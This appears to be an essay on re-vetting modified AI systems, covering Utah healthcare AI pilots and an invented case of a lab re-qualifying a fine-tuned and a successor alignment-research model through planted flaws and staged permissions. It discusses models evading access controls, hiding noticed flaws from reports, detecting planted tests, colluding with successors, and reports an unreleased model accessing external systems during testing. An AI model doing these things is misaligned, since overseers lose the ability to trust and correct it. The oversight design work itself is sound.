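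Utah's newer agreements correct some of the other weaknesses. A physician chosen by the licensing board will oversee the reviews of Nolla's prescriptions. Two other companies, August AI and Expect Fitness, need written approval before they can reduce human oversight, according to HealthDay. August AI, which also renews prescriptions, has a list that ranks drugs by risk. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reports that the state is bringing in outside evaluators. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes the same move from review in advance to review afterwards.

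Some proposed laws would make stages permanent. The Cicero Institute's model bill, *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), would start a company on a two-year provisional license and base its permissions on how independently the AI acts and how urgent the patient's condition is. But ALEC's *Clinical AI Services Act*, a draft of the same bill, would make the rules hard to tighten, because any general rule that materially restricts licensed AI services would need the support of two thirds of an advisory board and substantial evidence of a risk to patients. A rule that sent every retrained model back to supervised work might well count as such a restriction.

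### A research model learns to write better code

The same approach can work for an AI model trusted with safety research, as in this invented case. A laboratory's model reviews about 50 plans for alignment experiments each week. It looks for flaws, such as an honesty test that a dishonest model could easily pass. After two years, it is allowed to comment on plans, start small experiments without asking anyone, correct the code of running experiments, and review the tests the laboratory uses to vet new models. The laboratory then fine-tunes it on 20,000 programming exercises, rewarding it when its code passes automated tests.

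The fine-tuning changed the weights but not the instructions, tools or access controls, so the software that limits which files the model can open still works. The laboratory can be less sure of the model's judgment, because a model that has learned to make tests pass may now be less likely to notice when an experiment succeeds for the wrong reason.

The laboratory therefore suspends all the new version's reviewing permissions and lets the baseline version keep reviewing. The new version can start writing code immediately, provided a researcher reviews it before it runs. The update was for writing code, so the laboratory gets most of the benefit without waiting.

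The laboratory gives partial credit for the baseline version's record. That version has completed 5,000 reviews, but the laboratory considers only the 2,500 that are at least a year old, because newer ones may contain errors that nobody has found yet. None of the 2,500 is known to have let through a flaw that reversed an experiment's conclusion. The laboratory counts one in ten of these, or 250, but counts none toward permission to review the tests for new models, where a mistake could let a faulty model through.

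Both versions then review 250 plans in which researchers have planted difficult flaws. In some of these plans, the author presses for quick approval or asks the model to leave a problem out of its report. By the earlier formula for paired comparisons, 250 plans are enough for a five-point margin if the versions disagree on about 10 percent of them. The laboratory adds 100 sound plans so that a version that objects to everything fails.

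If the new version passes, it regains its permissions in this order:

| Stage | What the new version may do | Number of reviews | Share that people check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow | Write reviews that the experimenters don't see | 100 | All |
| Advice | Comment on plans | 200 | All |
| Small experiments | Also start experiments below a cost limit | 400 | 30%, at random |
| Regular work | Also correct code in running experiments | No limit | 10%, at random |

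The first two stages produce 300 fully checked reviews. If these contain no serious errors, combining them with the 250 from the old record would put the upper bound on the rate of serious errors at about 0.5 percent. The new version would reach regular work after 14 weeks, but a person would still have to approve every review of a test for new models.

The laboratory also writes down what would end the trial. The trial ends if the model tries even once to get around the access controls, or if its written reasoning shows even once that it noticed a serious flaw but left it out of its report. During the third stage, researchers mix 40 more planted flaws into the ordinary work. If the baseline version catches 85 percent of such flaws, the new version fails if it catches 29 or fewer. A version as good as the baseline would fail by chance about 3 percent of the time, while one that catches only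 65 percent would fail about 88 percent of the time.

If the trial ends, the laboratory returns the work to the baseline version and rechecks every experiment the new version started. A repaired version begins again at the shadow stage because the repair is another modification.

### Errors that stay hidden

The 0.5 percent bound assumes that checkers notice every serious error, which is optimistic in alignment research. When the summary tool omits an allergy, a pharmacist can find it in the chart. But if a model reviews a test for deception and misses a flaw, the person checking its review may miss it too, and the flaw can stay hidden for months.

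Suppose the laboratory waits for problems to appear, and half of all serious errors are discovered within six months. The table shows what 200 reviews with no known errors would rule out, depending on how long ago the model wrote them.

| Age of the 200 reviews | Share of errors that would have come to light | Upper bound on the rate of serious errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 11% | 14% |
| 3 months | 29% | 5% |
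| 6 months | 50% | 3% |
| 12 months | 75% | 2% |
| If every error were visible at once | 100% | 1.5% |

A clean first month therefore provides about as much evidence as 22 reviews whose errors would show immediately. Collecting more reviews helps less than it seems to if they are all recent.

Planted flaws avoid the wait because the researchers know the right answer from the start. But people can plant only the kinds of flaw they have thought of. The laboratory can also give the new version the original proposals for old experiments whose flaws took months to emerge. This works only if the model's training data doesn't include the later corrections. The laboratory should also have people recheck a sample of the first-stage reviews after six months, when later results may have exposed mistakes.

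Some errors go undetected. If the model wrongly advises against a promising experiment, nobody runs it, so nobody learns that the advice was bad. To detect such errors, the laboratory could run a few of the rejected experiments anyway, chosen at random from the cheap and safe ones.

The same difficulty limits what we can learn from studies of AI systems that do alignment research autonomously. Researchers need a score to compare such systems, so they tend to choose problems where a better answer is easy to recognize. Success would show that a system can find solutions when it has a reliable score to aim at, but it would be much weaker evidence that the system gives sound advice when nobody can yet tell a good answer from a persuasive one.

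### A successor trained from scratch

Now suppose that the laboratory replaces the model with a successor that shares none of its weights. Several answers change.

| | Fine-tuned version | Successor |
|---|---|---|
| Permission during testing | Writes code that a researcher reviews | None |
| Old reviews that count | 250 | 0 |
| Planted flaws in the first test | 250 | About 620 |
| Reviews that people check in full | 300 | 550 |
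| Reviews at the 30 percent stage | 400 | 1,000 |
| Time from shadow stage to regular work | 14 weeks | 31 weeks |

The old reviews don't count because a different model wrote them, so the successor needs 550 new ones to reach the same bound. The first test is larger because unrelated models make different mistakes. If they disagree on 25 percent of the plans instead of 10 percent, the laboratory needs about two and a half times as many plans to apply the same margin. The third stage is longer because the laboratory doesn't yet know where the successor tends to make mistakes.

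The access controls and the conditions for ending the trial still apply. The laboratory can also reuse planted flaws that it has kept secret. It should add a condition that the trial stops if the successor can tell planted flaws from real work.

If a successor arrives every six months, a 31-week trial ends after the next model is available. The laboratory could vet every second successor and use the others only for work that people can easily check. It could also let each successor comment on plans after the first two stages, which take 11 weeks, so that a model that never reaches the last stage is still useful. Shortening the trial to fit the release schedule would be worse, because the schedule doesn't affect how much evidence the laboratory needs.

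### Should the old version vet the new one?

People limit how fast these trials can run. The baseline version could read all of a successor's reviews within hours, and it can compare thousands of reviews for inconsistencies that a tired researcher would miss. It also has a longer record than any other model the laboratory could use.

How much this helps depends on whether the two models make the same mistakes. Suppose each misses 15 percent of difficult flaws. If their mistakes are unrelated, about 2 percent of those flaws will get past both. If the old model also misses 80 percent of the flaws that the new one misses, 12 percent will get past both, and the second check adds very little. A fine-tuned version is likely to share many mistakes with the model it came from. A successor trained from scratch may share fewer, but it could have picked up the old model's faults if the old model wrote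 some of its training data.

The laboratory can measure this overlap by planting flaws and counting how many of the successor's misses the old version catches. It can't use this method to measure whether the old version would deliberately overlook its successor's misconduct. The successor may also be capable enough to write a flawed argument that convinces the old version.

A sensible compromise is to let the old version raise objections but not grant permissions, because a wrong objection wastes perhaps an hour of a researcher's time, while a faulty successor that is wrongly cleared may help vet the next model. People should still check a random sample of the reviews in which the old version found no problems, and a model from another developer could check them too.

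### Safety cases during training

A laboratory needs a way to combine this evidence before moving a model to the next stage. Engineers in other fields use a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. For the third stage of the fine-tuned model's trial, the laboratory would have to argue that the model can safely start small experiments. It would cite the planted-flaw results, the 300 checked reviews and the cost limit, but not a good result on coding, and would state what would prove the argument wrong.

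A developer could also require a safety case before a training run continues. A model can do harm before release if it has tools and network access during training or testing. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that an unreleased OpenAI model accessed external systems during internal cyber testing. OpenAI tightened its controls and paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results. OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* in September that it had restarted the run on August 28.

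Under a standing requirement, the developer would pause the run at fixed points to decide whether to continue, without waiting for an incident. At each pause, it would test a saved copy of the model and argue that its controls could contain the model it expected to have by the next pause. If it couldn't make that argument, the run would stay paused.

This is harder than arguing for a release, because the model keeps changing after the developer makes the argument. The developer would need to set conditions for stopping training early, such as an unexpected jump in the model's ability to break into computers. The developer would also be judging its own argument while expensive computers sat idle, so someone outside the training team should have the power to reject the argument. If the trusted research model helped design the tests that the safety case relies on, its hidden errors could weaken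 the argument for training its successor.

### What delay costs

In medicine, delay can harm people. The Utah policy office's May memorandum cites an estimate that links about 125,000 US deaths a year to patients not taking their drugs as prescribed. If quick renewals kept more people on their drugs, a slow trial could lead to avoidable deaths. But about three months into the pilot, the office acknowledged that it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. The possible benefit is a good reason to run the trial efficiently. It would be a stronger reason to skip stages if the state knew how many patients would otherwise have gone without their drugs.

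We can estimate when the research model's trial would pay for itself. Suppose each check and each planted flaw takes two hours of a researcher's time, at $150 an hour. The fine-tuned version needs 420 checks and 290 planted flaws before regular work, which cost about $213,000. Suppose also a 10 percent chance that the fine-tuning did harm, and that a harmed version would miss two more serious flaws in every 100 reviews. Over six months and 1,300 reviews, a harmed version would miss 26 more flaws, so with a 10 percent chance of harm, the expected number is 2.6. If the trial prevented all of these extra misses, it would pay for itself when a missed flaw does more than about $82,000 of damage.

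Many small experiments cost little to repeat, so the laboratory could reasonably run a lighter trial before letting the new version start them. A flawed test that clears a dangerous model for release could do far more damage. The laboratory should therefore spend most of its checking time on whether the new version can test other models, even if the new version writes code for a year before anyone trusts it with that work.
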